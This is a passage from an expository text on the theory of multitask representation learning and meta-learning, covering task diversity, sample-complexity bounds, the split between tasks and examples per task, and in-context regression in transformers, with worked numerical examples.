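Error on the training tasks falls with the total amount of data even without diversity. Together, $T$ linear tasks have $dK$ unknown numbers in the representation and $K$ in each head. If the noise has variance 1, each unknown number adds about $1/(nT)$ to the average squared error on the training tasks. The total is about

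$$\frac{dK}{nT} + \frac{K}{n}.$$

If the training tasks are diverse, a low training error guarantees a low average error on new tasks. Suppose the learned representation loses a fraction $s$ of the signal along one direction $u$. A task with head $w$ then has an extra error of $s\,(w\cdot u)^2$. Averaged over the training tasks, this is at least $s\nu$, so $s$ must be small if the training error is low. Averaged over new tasks whose heads have length 1 and are equally likely to point in any direction, the extra error is $s/K$, which is at most $1/(K\nu)$ times the training error. When the training heads are spread evenly, $\nu = 1/K$ and this factor is 1.

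Adding the cost of learning the new head gives the rate that Du and colleagues prove, up to constants and logarithms:

$$\frac{dK}{nT} + \frac{K}{m}.$$

The term $K/n$ has disappeared because their theorem assumes that $n$ is at least $m/c$, so $K/n$ is no larger than $K/m$.

Suppose there are $d = 1{,}000$ input dimensions, $K = 10$ features, $T = 20$ training tasks with $n = 5{,}000$ examples each, and $m = 100$ examples of the new task. The representation contributes $10{,}000/100{,}000 = 0.1$ to the error and the new head contributes $10/100 = 0.1$, for a total of about 0.2. Without transfer, if the task's weights could point in any direction, even the best learner could recover on average only a tenth of the signal from the 100 examples, which leaves an error of at least 0.9. Comparing with the corresponding rate for learning the new task alone, $d/m = 10$, would exaggerate the benefit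 of transfer, because always predicting zero gives an error of only about 1 when the head has length 1.

The guarantee is weaker for a particular new task than for an average one. If a user cares about one fixed task, Du and colleagues' bound becomes

$$\frac{dK^2}{nT} + \frac{K^2}{n} + \frac{K}{m},$$

which is 1.12 in the example and therefore no better than predicting zero. The new task might depend entirely on the direction that the representation captures worst.

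Tripuraneni and colleagues use a simple estimator that pools the examples from all training tasks. It averages $y^2 xx^\top$ over these examples and takes the $K$ leading eigenvectors. For normally distributed inputs with variance 1 in every direction, squared outputs tend to be larger when the input lies along a direction that the tasks use. The average therefore has the same background value in every direction, plus a bonus equal to twice the tasks' mean squared weight on that direction. With 10 evenly used features, heads of length 1 and noise of variance 1, the background is 2 and the bonus is 0.2. A direction that no training task uses gets no bonus, so the estimator cannot distinguish it from the 990 irrelevant directions.

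A poorly estimated representation can make the new task harder to learn. For this estimator and evenly spread heads, transfer should help when $dK^2/(nT)$ is well below $d/m$, so $nT$ must be well above $K^2m$. Tripuraneni and colleagues ran a simulation that did not meet this condition, with $d = 100$, $K = 5$, only 5 examples per training task and 2,500 examples of the new task. Ordinary regression on the new task alone did much better than regression on the learned features. By this rule of thumb, transfer would have needed well over 12,500 training tasks to help.

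### Fewer tasks than features

If we reduce the number of training tasks to $T = 5$ but give each one 20,000 examples, the total is still 100,000. The formula no longer applies, even though it would still give $0.1 + 0.1$, because five heads can't span a ten-dimensional feature space, so $\nu = 0$.

Even with unlimited data on each of the five training tasks, the learner would know their weights exactly but could identify only five directions of the shared representation. The other five could lie anywhere in the remaining 995 dimensions, and the training data contain no information about where. The weight vector of a new task with a randomly oriented head has, on average, half its squared length in the five known directions. The learner loses the other half, except for what it can recover by searching those 995 dimensions with the new task's own 100 examples.

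With unlimited $n$, the average loss is a fraction $1 - T/K$ of the signal until $T$ reaches $K$, and zero from then on. The number of tasks therefore acts as a threshold here, whereas the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate describes slow improvement. With fewer than $K$ tasks, the representation stays incomplete however much data each task has, but once there are at least $K$, more data per task can make up for having fewer tasks.

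The threshold is this sharp only because each head mixes all the features, so every new task adds a direction. If each task uses just one feature, later tasks often repeat earlier ones. For $K = 10$ equally common features and unlimited $n$, the average share of a new task's signal that the learner loses is:

| Training tasks | Heads mix all features | Each head uses one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 59% |
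| 10 | 0% | 35% |
| 20 | 0% | 12% |
| 30 | 0% | 4% |

The last column is $(1 - 1/K)^T$, the chance that none of the $T$ tasks uses a given feature. If each task uses one of ten features at random, it takes about 29 tasks on average to see all ten.

### A bound with the diversity constant

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extended this argument to general representations, heads and losses. They say that training tasks have diversity $\nu$ if, for every candidate representation $h'$,

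$$\text{worst excess risk on a new task} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\nu}\times\text{average excess risk on the training tasks} \;+\; \epsilon,$$

where both sides use the best heads for $h'$, and the worst case is over a chosen set of new tasks. The small constant $\epsilon$ allows for new tasks that the training tasks cover only approximately. With linear heads and squared loss, this reduces to the condition on the least-used direction.

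If $C(\mathcal{H})$ and $C(\mathcal{F})$ measure the complexity of the representation and head classes, the excess risk on a new task is then, up to constants and logarithms, at most

$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{H}) + T\,C(\mathcal{F})}{nT}} + \sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{F})}{m}} + \epsilon.$$

The term for the representation shrinks as $nT$ grows, but the term for the training heads, $C(\mathcal{F})/n$ inside the root, shrinks only as $n$ grows, because each task has its own head.

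The bound's generality makes it much weaker in practice. For yes-or-no tasks with linear features, which the paper handles with logistic regression, the representation part is $\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{dK^2/(nT)}$. In the running example, this part is 10 even with the best possible $\nu$ of 0.1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take a billion training examples, or 50 million for each of the 20 tasks.

Part of the weakness comes from the square root. Watkins, Ullah and colleagues, in *Optimistic Rates for Multi-Task Representation Learning*, keep the same diversity condition but assume a smooth loss, such as squared loss. Let $L^*$ be the lowest average risk that any allowed predictors reach on the training tasks, and let $C = C(\mathcal{H}) + T\,C(\mathcal{F})$. Before the diversity factor, their representation part is of order

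$$\sqrt{\frac{L^*\,C}{nT}} + \frac{C}{nT}.$$

If $C/(nT)$ is 0.01, the earlier square root is 0.1, but with $L^* = 0.01$ this expression is 0.02. The rate moves from $1/\sqrt{nT}$ towards $1/(nT)$ as the unavoidable loss $L^*$ shrinks.

Neither result gives the size of $\nu$, which depends on which tasks the learner gets. Suppose the true heads are random draws from a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction, and $K = 10$. The ideal value of $\nu$ is then 0.1. With 10 tasks, the typical value is less than a hundredth of that, because ten random heads nearly always leave some direction almost unused. With 20 tasks it is about an eighth of the ideal, with 100 about half, and with 1,000 about five sixths. So $\nu$ rises just above zero once $T$ reaches $K$, but getting it close to the ideal takes several times as many random tasks.

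Dividing by $\nu$ overstates the damage for an average new task, which rarely points along the least-used direction. For randomly oriented heads and large $n$, the representation part of the average error in linear regression is about

$$\frac{dK}{n\,(T-K-1)}.$$

With 20 tasks and $n = 5{,}000$, this is about 0.22, roughly twice the 0.1 from evenly spread heads. With 100 tasks the difference is only about 12%.

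The factor is unavoidable for the least-used direction itself. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that when the training heads are reasonably well spread, any method can learn features that are off by an angle whose sine is of order $\sqrt{dK/(\nu nT)}$. Their estimator's error matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

A rare feature also makes $\nu$ small. If only 1% of tasks use some feature, $\nu$ will be about 0.01 or lower, even with thousands of training tasks. But a randomly drawn new task rarely needs that feature, so keeping the average risk low takes less diversity than guarding against failure on every possible new task.

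### Choosing the tasks deliberately

These theorems hold for any list of diverse tasks, including one chosen by hand, unlike Maurer and colleagues' bound for new tasks.

Choosing tasks deliberately can be much more efficient than drawing them at random. In the shape and colour example, if the representation has room for both features, one shape task and one colour task are enough to cover them. Two tasks drawn at random are of the same kind about half the time, which leaves one feature uncovered. With ten features, 20 tasks that use each feature equally give $\nu$ its ideal value, which is eight times what 20 random heads typically give.

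But a person can only choose tasks to cover features they already suspect are useful, and the purpose of training is to find out which features are useful. Hand-picked tasks also don't show how common each kind of task is in the environment. If the representation has room for shape or colour but not both, a hand-picked set with equal numbers of shape and colour tasks gives no basis for choosing which to keep.

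A single dataset can contain many tasks. Xu and Tewari (2021), in *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions*, prove that one problem with several outputs can be as diverse as several separate tasks. Du and colleagues make a similar remark about classification with many diverse classes. This matters for the common practice in computer vision of training a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then reusing its features. ImageNet classification is nominally one task, but separating hundreds of classes can require a wide range of features.

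To test the effect of extra outputs, Xu and Tewari ran a simulation in which they trained networks on one regression problem with several outputs, then froze the representation and fitted a new single-output problem. They kept the number of outputs times the number of training inputs at 4,000, so more outputs meant fewer inputs. Over 100 runs, the average error on the new problem and its variability fell as the number of outputs grew. In a separate test, raising the number of training inputs from 1,000 to 10,000 made no significant difference.

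Another way to guarantee coverage is to restrict the new tasks instead of choosing the training tasks. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* gives an example in which the representation is a single number and a head can be any increasing curve that is not too steep. The example considers only new tasks whose heads are close to weighted averages of the training heads. Then $\nu$ is at least $1/T$, because even a new task identical to the worst training task has an error at most $T$ times the training average. The factor $1/\nu$ may grow with $T$, but so does the set of new tasks that the guarantee covers.

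Du and colleagues do something similar when they replace the limit of $K$ features with a limit on the size of the weights. They assume the new task's weights are a random combination of the training tasks' weights. This version has no threshold at $K$ because the new task can't require a direction the training tasks didn't use. With five training tasks, the guarantee covers only combinations of those five.

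### Nonlinear heads can need exponentially many tasks

The threshold at $K$ depends on the heads being linear. If two representations give the same results with linear heads on $K$ independent tasks, they also do so on every combination of those tasks. This doesn't hold for nonlinear heads.

Xu and Tewari consider heads of the form

$$f(z) = \max\big(0,\; w\cdot z - (1-\varepsilon/2)\big),$$

where the feature vector $z$ and the weights $w$ have length at most 1. Such a head outputs zero unless $z$ points almost exactly along $w$, so each task reveals something about only a small region of the feature space. The number of regions to cover grows exponentially with $K$.

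They prove that if there are at most

$$2^{K\log(1/\varepsilon)-1}$$

training tasks, whatever those tasks are, then some wrong representation can fit all of them perfectly and still have an error of $\varepsilon^2/32$ on some new task. With $K = 10$, $\varepsilon = 1/2$ and logarithms to base 2, that is 512 tasks. With $\varepsilon = 1/4$ it is 524,288. Linear heads would need ten. The error looks small, but these heads never output more than $\varepsilon/2$, so it is an eighth of the largest possible squared output.

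Unlimited data per task doesn't change this result, because the wrong representation has no error on the training tasks. Choosing the tasks carefully doesn't help either, because the theorem covers every set of that size. But the theorem describes the worst case, in which the input distribution and the true representation are the ones that make the chosen tasks least informative.

For other classes of heads, Xu and Tewari give a lower bound based on the eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of tasks on which two representations must agree to guarantee that they agree on all the others. If the number of training tasks $T$ is below this dimension, the worst-case error on a new task can be at least $T/2$ times the average training error. This problem does not arise when all the heads are close to combinations of a few known functions, because a well-chosen set of at most that many tasks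 is then diverse.

The difficulty comes from nonlinear heads on the training tasks, and the new task can still have a more complicated head. Xu and Tewari prove that if the training tasks are diverse and use linear heads, the representation transfers to a new task with several extra network layers. The features learned with linear heads are enough for the deeper head to build on, though the new task still needs enough examples to fit the extra layers.

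Their simulations agree with the theory on this point. When they put one, two or three nonlinear layers between the representation and the training outputs, transfer did not significantly beat training on the new task from scratch, and with two or three layers it hurt performance. Someone who wants to reuse a representation may therefore do better to train it with simple heads, even if more flexible heads would fit the training tasks more closely.

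### When the shared features fit only approximately

Real tasks are unlikely to share exactly $K$ features. Datta, Hengartner and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Insight into Meta-Learning via Predictor Subspace Characterization*, let each linear task depart from the shared directions a little. A task's weights have variance 1 along each of the $K$ shared directions and a smaller variance $\varphi$ along each of the other $d-K$. The shared directions then account for a fraction

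$$\frac{K}{K+\varphi(d-K)}$$

of the total variance. They call $\varphi$ "task diversity", so in their paper more diversity means less in common, almost the opposite of the usage here.

Small departures from the shared directions add up in high dimensions. With $d = 1{,}000$, $K = 10$ and $\varphi = 0.01$, the shared directions account for only half the variance, so even a perfect ten-feature representation would miss the other half.

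The departures also bring back an error that depends only on the number of tasks. With unlimited $n$, every task's weights can be estimated exactly, but those weights now include a random part unrelated to the shared directions. That part belongs to the task itself, so more examples can't remove it, but averaging over more tasks reduces its effect. If $T$ is well above $K$, a standard approximation for principal components gives the lost share of each shared direction as about $\varphi d/T$. In this example, that is 10% with 100 tasks and 1% with 1,000, whatever the value of $n$.

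Datta and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion with a Bayesian model. They find that recovery of the shared directions depends on the fraction of variance along them, the number of tasks and the number of examples per task. When the fit is only approximate, more examples per task can make up for having fewer tasks only to a limited extent.

### Learning a representation that makes heads simpler

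In the linear rate, once the representation is nearly perfect, the error is $K/m$ and only more examples of the new task can reduce it. Fukuchi and colleagues analyse a case where training data can also change how quickly the error falls as $m$ grows.

Their heads can be as complex as necessary. Let $J$ measure a head's complexity, such as its number of nonzero weights. A more complex head can fit the task better, but it takes more data to learn. If the best head of complexity $J$ has an error of order $J^{-2\alpha}$, the best compromise gives a total error of order

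$$\left(\frac{m}{\ln m}\right)^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha+1}.$$

A better representation has a larger $\alpha$ because simple heads already fit well on top of it. With $m = 1{,}000$, the error, ignoring constants, is about 0.083 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.019 for $\alpha = 2$.

To find such a representation, the learner tries heads of increasing complexity on every training task. For each task, it uses Lepski's method to pick the lowest complexity beyond which further increases change the predictions by no more than noise would. It then chooses the representation that minimizes the highest complexity picked for any task. More examples per task make these estimates more accurate, and the exponent gets within order $1/(\ln n)^\gamma$ of the best possible one, for some positive $\gamma$.

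Suppose the best exponent is 0.8 and the shortfall is exactly $1/\ln n$. The exponent is then 0.58 with $n = 100$ examples per training task and 0.69 with $n = 10{,}000$. For a new task with $m = 1{,}000$, this increase in $n$ reduces the error from about 0.055 to 0.032.

The required number of training tasks grows like a power of $\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of examples per task. If that power is two, increasing $n$ from 100 to 10,000 raises the requirement from about 21 tasks to about 85, up to a constant factor. The theorem assumes that every kind of task is reasonably likely to come up. This is also a coverage condition, but on the distribution that supplies the tasks instead of on a fixed list.

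Fukuchi and colleagues also need the class of representations to satisfy two complexity conditions at once, and they say that finding a concrete class that does is an open problem. Their experiments test a simpler version of the idea by adding a penalty on the size of the network's weights to four existing methods. They trained the networks on one set of images and adapted them to another. The penalty improved accuracy for a given number of adaptation examples. This result supports the preference for simple predictors, but the experiments don't test how many tasks the theorem requires.

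### Is diversity a convenient assumption?

A theory that assumes the training tasks cover the new one may seem circular. Reviewers raised this objection to *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, which was published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2020. One reviewer felt that the quantities were "conveniently defined" to make the results follow and that the paper hardly explained what diversity meant. Another objected that the theory assumes a true shared representation, and said that practitioners often train on only one or two complex tasks.

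The authors' response persuaded the first reviewer to raise the score from 6 to 7 and ask them to add its discussion of diversity to the paper. The published version explains that the training tasks must be diverse because if none of them uses some component of the representation, the data can't distinguish the true component from a false one. The second reviewer still wanted to know why training on one hard task can help with many easier ones. Xu and Tewari later gave a partial answer by showing that a single problem with many outputs can be diverse. Tripuraneni and colleagues leave the other assumption, that the classes contain the true representation and heads, as a question for future work.

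In the linear case, diversity is more than a convenient assumption. The matching lower bound shows that every method does worse when $\nu$ is small, and that no method can recover the missing direction when $\nu = 0$. For general heads, the objection that the assumption is merely convenient is stronger, because the definition of diversity almost states that transfer works, and someone still has to prove that a given set of tasks satisfies it.

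The condition is harder to check on real data. *Understanding Few-Shot Multi-Task Representation Learning Theory*, a 2022 article on the ICLR Blog Track, separates assumptions that practitioners can only hope are true, such as well-behaved inputs, from those that can guide training, such as diverse heads and heads of similar length. The theorems refer to the true heads, which are unknown, but a training method can encourage the learned heads to spread out. According to the article, Bouniot and colleagues found striking differences between popular methods depending on whether they satisfied these two conditions, which mattered for learning from few examples.

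Spread-out learned heads are still weak evidence that the training tasks cover every shared feature. With five training tasks and ten true features, the learner can fit every task with five features, and the five heads may look diverse even though the data gives no sign of the other five features. More tasks allow a better check. If 20 tasks fit well with only ten features, the later tasks added no new directions, which is some evidence that the learner has found them all. Training on 19 tasks and testing on the twentieth gives similar evidence.

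Such checks work only if the available tasks resemble the future ones. If 5% of tasks use a feature, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 available tasks use it, and then every check on those tasks can succeed even if the representation lacks that feature.

Diversity in the theorems' sense also doesn't guarantee that a neural network will benefit from varied tasks. Datta and colleagues cite experiments by Kumar and colleagues (2022) in which training on repeated or similar tasks also helped. They report that this is because networks with limited capacity, or training that gets stuck in poor solutions, rarely achieve the predicted gains from diversity.

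## Dividing a fixed amount of data between more tasks and larger tasks

Suppose a learner can afford $N = nT$ labelled examples and may divide them between tasks in any way. For judging one fixed representation with ideal heads, substituting $T = N/n$ into the earlier variance formula gives

$$\frac{n\,\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{N}.$$

When the total number of examples $N$ is fixed, the error from sampling examples doesn't depend on how they are divided among tasks. The error from sampling tasks grows with the number of examples per task, $n$, because a larger $n$ leaves fewer tasks. The best choice is therefore one example per task.

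A learner that has to fit its own heads can't go that far. In the earlier example, 55% of tasks depend on shape and 45% on colour, and the representation has room for one feature. A single example fits either feature, because the head can choose which shape or colour counts as "yes". With $n$ examples, the wrong feature still fits perfectly with probability $2^{1-n}$. If the learner keeps the feature that fits more tasks perfectly, 1,200 examples give these results:

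| Examples per task | Tasks | Tasks that reveal their kind, on average | Chance of keeping the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 600 | 300 | 4% |
| 3 | 400 | 300 | 4% |
| 10 | 120 | 120 | 14% |
| 100 | 12 | 12 | 37% |

When the total amount of data is fixed, the best split uses very small tasks, though each needs more than one example. Tasks must be larger when the heads are more flexible, because a more flexible head can fit more examples by chance.

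### The smallest task that carries any evidence

For half-space heads on $K$ linear features, Aliakbarpour and colleagues found the exact minimum number of examples needed per task. In the realizable case, $K+2$ examples per task are enough to learn the representation, given enough tasks. With $K+1$, no number of tasks is enough unless the learner can assume something about how the inputs are distributed.

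With two features, each example is a point in a plane and each head is a straight line with "yes" on one side. If three points don't all lie on one line, some head fits them however they are labelled, so three such examples can't distinguish a good representation from a bad one. But if four points form a square, with opposite corners sharing a label and adjacent corners differing, no straight line separates the two labels, so the representation must be wrong for that task. Since heads on $K$ features can fit almost any $K+1$ labelled points, evidence against a representation can first appear when a task has $K+2$ examples.

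Paul Kirchberger proved in 1903 that if no half-space separates a labelled set of points in $K$ dimensions, then some subset of at most $K+2$ of them is also inseparable. A learner can therefore look for a representation under which every training task's $K+2$ examples are separable. This test makes less sense if the tasks are not realizable, because even the best representation will fail it on some tasks.

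With $K+2$ examples per training task, the learner can't determine how well any head works, or even estimate a candidate representation's error on a single task. Using the finished representation on a new task takes on the order of $K/\varepsilon^2$ examples to fit the head, which is more than each training task supplied.

### The price in tasks

The number of tasks in the guarantee is

$$T = dK^2\cdot O\!\left(\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)^{K+2},$$

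which is linear in the input dimension but exponential in the number of features. The exponent comes from how rarely a tiny sample exposes a bad representation. To bound that probability, Aliakbarpour and colleagues imagine drawing a larger sample first, of size $M$ proportional to $\frac{K}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$. If even the best head has an error of $\varepsilon$, this sample is inseparable with probability at least one half. By Kirchberger's theorem, it then contains $K+2$ points that are inseparable on their own. A random choice of $K+2$ points from the $M$ hits exactly that subset with probability at least $1/\binom{M}{K+2}$. Choosing at random from a random sample is the same as drawing $K+2$ examples directly, so a small task exposes the representation with at least half that probability.

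An example with $K = 5$ shows how rare this can be. Suppose a bad representation sends all of a task's examples to seven spots, six with probability 0.1 each and one with probability 0.4. Some half-space labels any six spots correctly, but none labels all seven. The best head gives up one of the small spots and has an error of 0.1. A sample exposes the problem only if it includes all seven spots. If 3,500 examples come from tasks like this, the results are:

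| Examples per task | Tasks | Chance that a task exposes the problem | Tasks that expose it, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 583 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 500 | 0.2% | 1 |
| 30 | 117 | 76% | 89 |
| 100 | 35 | almost 100% | 35 |

Seven examples per task are enough in principle, but 30 per task is a far better use of the same data budget. Beyond 30, additional examples from the same task are mostly redundant.

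The general guarantees show the same pattern. With $d = 100$, $K = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring constants, one guarantee uses seven examples per task and requires about 9 trillion tasks. A second guarantee, for the realizable case, uses on the order of $\frac{K}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$ examples per task, or about 115, and requires about 1.3 million tasks. The total falls from 60 trillion examples to 150 million. Both figures are upper bounds, and nobody has shown that every method needs the exponential number of tasks.

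The result is still a reason to collect data from sources too small to learn from individually. Aliakbarpour and colleagues give the example of foundation models, large general-purpose models whose developers increasingly add small datasets from many subpopulations. Developers usually do this to improve accuracy for those groups, but a few examples from each can also improve the shared representation for groups with plenty of data.

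### Converting between multitask learning and learning-to-learn

With only $K+2$ examples per task, a learner can find a representation that works for new tasks and still be unable to solve the tasks it trained on. Solving the training tasks requires a good head for each one, which takes on the order of $K/\varepsilon$ examples per task. This reverses the usual asymmetry, in which transferring to new tasks is harder than solving the training tasks.

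Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove that the two problems become almost equally hard once each task has enough data to fit its head, provided that the learner may keep its data instead of committing to one representation. The proof converts a learner for either problem into a learner for the other.

The refitting method described earlier turns a multitask learner into one for new tasks. It puts the new task in a random position among the others, so the multitask learner cannot treat it differently. If the multitask learner's average excess error is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the expected excess error on the new task is at most $2\varepsilon$.

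The opposite conversion starts with $T$ fixed tasks and treats them as the whole environment. It draws $T$ times from them with replacement and gives the drawn tasks to the learning-to-learn method. Some tasks are drawn repeatedly and must supply $n$ fresh examples each time. With 10,000 tasks, there is at least a 90% chance that none is drawn more than 24 times, so $24n$ examples per task are enough for this step, plus the examples needed to fit each final head. In general, the conversion multiplies the number of examples per task for this step by a factor of order $\ln T$.

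Sharing a representation also saves data only when there are enough tasks. Aliakbarpour and colleagues show that for half-spaces with $T \le K$, multitask learning is as hard as solving $T$ separate problems in $d$ dimensions, because the representation can hold a separate feature for each task. Beyond $K$ tasks, the total number of samples required is of order $dK + KT$, so each extra task adds on the order of $K$ samples. If a learner is judged only on its training tasks, there is therefore no reason to spread a fixed amount of data over more of them.

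It is still unknown whether a learner that outputs a single representation can match the sample sizes that these conversions achieve.

### Small tasks in linear regression

The minimum of $K+2$ examples per task applies when the inputs can have any distribution. If the inputs are normally distributed with equal variance in every direction, tasks with fewer examples can also help. The pooled estimator that Tripuraneni and colleagues analyse does not fit a head to any training task, so a constant number of examples per task is enough, whatever $K$ is. It needs on the order of $dK$ tasks, up to logarithmic factors, to give a useful guarantee.

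That estimator is inexact, though. Even if the outputs contain no noise, its averages fluctuate with the inputs it happens to draw, so its error doesn't vanish. Thekumparampil, Jain and colleagues, in *Statistically and Computationally Efficient Linear Meta-representation Learning*, study a method closer to how people train neural networks. It alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the representation fixed and fit each task's head by least squares, using half of that task's examples.
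2. Hold the heads fixed and adjust the representation slightly to reduce the error on the other half, pooled across tasks.

The first step estimates only $K$ numbers per task, and the second combines evidence from many tasks, so no task has to supply close to $d$ examples. For a fixed number of features, the number of examples required per task grows only like a power of $\ln d$. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $K = 5$, and ignoring constants, noise and logarithms, the theorem requires about $K^2 = 25$ examples per task and $dK^2 = 250{,}000$ in total, which means 10,000 tasks. The guarantee by Du and colleagues requires well over 10,000 examples from each task.

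Once these minimums are met, the method's error in locating the shared features is of order $\sigma\sqrt{dK/(nT)}$ for well-spread heads, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. Any split of a fixed total $nT$ that meets the minimums therefore gives the same rate. The theorem requires normally distributed inputs, diverse tasks that share the features exactly, and a good starting point, though random starting points worked just as well in the simulations.

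The required $n$ grows with $\ln T$ because, with more tasks, it is more likely that at least one will, by chance, have inputs that make its fitted head wildly wrong. Thekumparampil and colleagues propose a version that skips such tasks, which removes the dependence on $T$ when there is little noise. The check for these tasks relies on the representation being linear, so it doesn't carry over directly to neural networks.

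The tasks don't all have to be the same size. In *Meta-learning for mixed linear regression* (2020), Kong, Somani and colleagues consider tasks that come from $J$ different regression problems, where the learner doesn't know which problem each task comes from. Many small tasks can replace large ones if about $J^{3/2}$ medium tasks with $\sqrt{J}$ examples each are also available. For $J = 100$, that is about 1,000 tasks of ten examples, up to logarithmic factors. Their follow-up, *Robust Meta-learning for Mixed Linear Regression with Small Batches* (2020), reduces the required size of the medium tasks to order $\ln J$.

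### Experiments with a fixed number of labels

In *How to Distribute Data across Tasks for Meta-learning?*, Cioba, Bromberg and colleagues (2021) varied how a fixed amount of training data was split between the number of tasks and the data per task. They trained networks with MAML on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-FS and *mini*-ImageNet. Each task was to tell apart five randomly chosen classes, and each test task came with five images per class for adaptation. For each total amount of data, they trained networks on different splits and tested them on 1,000 tasks.

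An intermediate number of tasks worked best. On CIFAR-FS, the best number of images per class was about 20 at small budgets and settled at about 7 as the budget grew. On *mini*-ImageNet, it rose from about 5 to about 10. With five classes per task, the best task sizes at large budgets were roughly 35 and 50 images. The accuracy curves were also flatter at large budgets, so a moderately wrong split reduced accuracy only slightly.

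We can see why the best task size might stop changing by adding the cost of fitting heads to the variance formula. Suppose each task's contribution has variance $a + b/n + c/n^2$, where $a$ comes from differences between tasks, $b/n$ from ordinary noise, and $c/n^2$ from fitting a predictor to few examples. Averaging over $T = N/n$ tasks gives

$$\frac{an + b + c/n}{N}.$$

This is smallest at $n = \sqrt{c/a}$. A larger $N$ lowers the whole curve but doesn't change the value of $n$ that minimizes it, so all the extra data should go into more tasks.

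Cioba and colleagues prove a result of this kind for MAML with one adaptation step, on regression tasks whose weights vary around a common average. For inputs with variance 1 and small adaptation steps of size $\alpha$, the best support set has about

$$\left[2\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\nu^2}\right)\right]^{1/3}\alpha^{4/3}\,d$$

examples, with a query set of the same size. Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\nu^2$ measures how much the weights vary between tasks. With $d = 1{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\sigma = \nu$, each set has about 74 examples. Noisier tasks should be larger and therefore fewer.

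The experiments on CIFAR-FS showed the same pattern. When Cioba and colleagues gave a fifth of the images random wrong labels, or chose each task's classes from the same broad category, the best number of images per class went up. But when they trained on 333 easy and 333 hard tasks, with about 50,000 labels in total, giving more labels to the easy tasks worked slightly better. They suggest that skills learned on easy tasks transfer to hard ones.

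The best split also depends on the training method. Al-Shedivat, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Data Efficiency of Meta-learning*, fixed the total at 300,000 labels on *mini*-ImageNet and on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Their tasks had one, three or five support images for each of five classes. MAML did much better with more tasks and fewer labels in each, while Reptile, a similar method, did better with fewer, larger tasks.

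Unlike MAML, Reptile has no separate query set, so overfitting within a task can make its training loss misleadingly low. Al-Shedivat and colleagues' bound for Reptile therefore has an additional term of order $1/n$, which adding tasks doesn't reduce.

The two experiments disagree somewhat about the best task size for MAML on *mini*-ImageNet. Al-Shedivat and colleagues got the best results from the smallest tasks they tried, whereas Cioba and colleagues found that about ten images per class worked best. The designs differ too much for these results to contradict each other directly. Al-Shedivat and colleagues used one query image per class and tried only three support sizes, while Cioba and colleagues divided each task's images equally between support and query sets.

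Both experiments also made new tasks by recombining a fixed pool of classes, so their results could understate the value of tasks that contain new classes.

Later work studies a similar question in ordinary pre-training, where classes play a role similar to tasks. *On the Trade-off of Intra-/Inter-class Diversity for Supervised Pre-training* (2023) compares datasets of 50,000 and 100,000 images with different numbers of classes. ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes did worse than other choices at both sizes. The paper recommends finding the best ratio of classes to images per class on a small dataset and keeping that ratio for a larger one. Both numbers then grow in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the total number of images, so doubling the dataset multiplies each by about 1.4. Cioba and colleagues' results would instead favor putting the whole increase into new tasks.

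*MESA* (2026), an evaluation framework for robots, reports an experiment that held training compute fixed while adding ten demonstrations from each of 736 extra tasks. The extra tasks gave no consistent improvement. One model's success rate rose from 42.2% to 54.4% on a set of spatial tests but fell from 11.6% to 8.7% on tests with new object categories. Because the total amount of data grew, the experiment doesn't show how to divide a fixed number of demonstrations.

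### When a new task costs more than a new example

Counting only labels treats a new task as free. In practice, someone may have to recruit a user, sign an agreement with a hospital or build a new test environment before collecting the first example. Suppose this costs $c_T$ per task and each example costs $c_E$. A budget $B$ then pays for $T = B/(c_T + n\,c_E)$ tasks, and the original variance formula, with ideal heads, is smallest at

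$$n = \frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_b}\sqrt{\frac{c_T}{c_E}}.$$

With $\sigma_b = 0.2$ and $\sigma_w = 0.4$, if setting up a task costs as much as 100 examples, each task should have 20 examples. A budget equal to the cost of 10,000 examples then pays for 83 tasks and gives a standard error of 0.024. With one example per task, the standard error is 0.045, because nearly all the money goes on setting up tasks. With 100 examples per task, it is 0.029. The best number of examples per task grows with the square root of the setup cost, so if setup costs 100 times as much, each task should be only ten times as large.

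Whether new tasks or more labelled examples per task are harder to get depends on the application. Al-Shedivat and colleagues discuss personalised models trained on data from many people's devices, where each user is a task. If the developer has to ask users about their preferences, labels are hard to collect but there may be plenty of users. If labels arrive automatically, the number of users may be the limit. The data is private, so the developer can't create extra tasks by mixing different users' examples, as image benchmarks do with classes. Thekumparampil and colleagues note that in crowdsourcing and bioinformatics, collecting data on new tasks can be easier than getting more data on existing ones.

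## Transformers trained on a limited set of regression tasks

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to learn a new task from examples in its prompt (the input it receives), without any change to its weights. For example, if the prompt contains several English words with their Spanish translations and then one more English word, a large language model will usually continue with the right translation. Large language models are transformers, neural networks built around a mechanism called attention, which lets the prediction at each position use everything earlier in the prompt.

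Researchers study the same ability with numbers instead of words. A prompt holds $m$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, where $y_i = w\cdot x_i$ plus some noise, followed by one more input whose output the network must predict. The hidden vector $w$ is the task. Training uses one or more prompts from each of $T$ tasks, so the number of examples per training task, $n$, is $m$ times the number of prompts per task. All tasks share the network's weights, which serve as the representation. The network's computation on the prompt replaces fitting a head.

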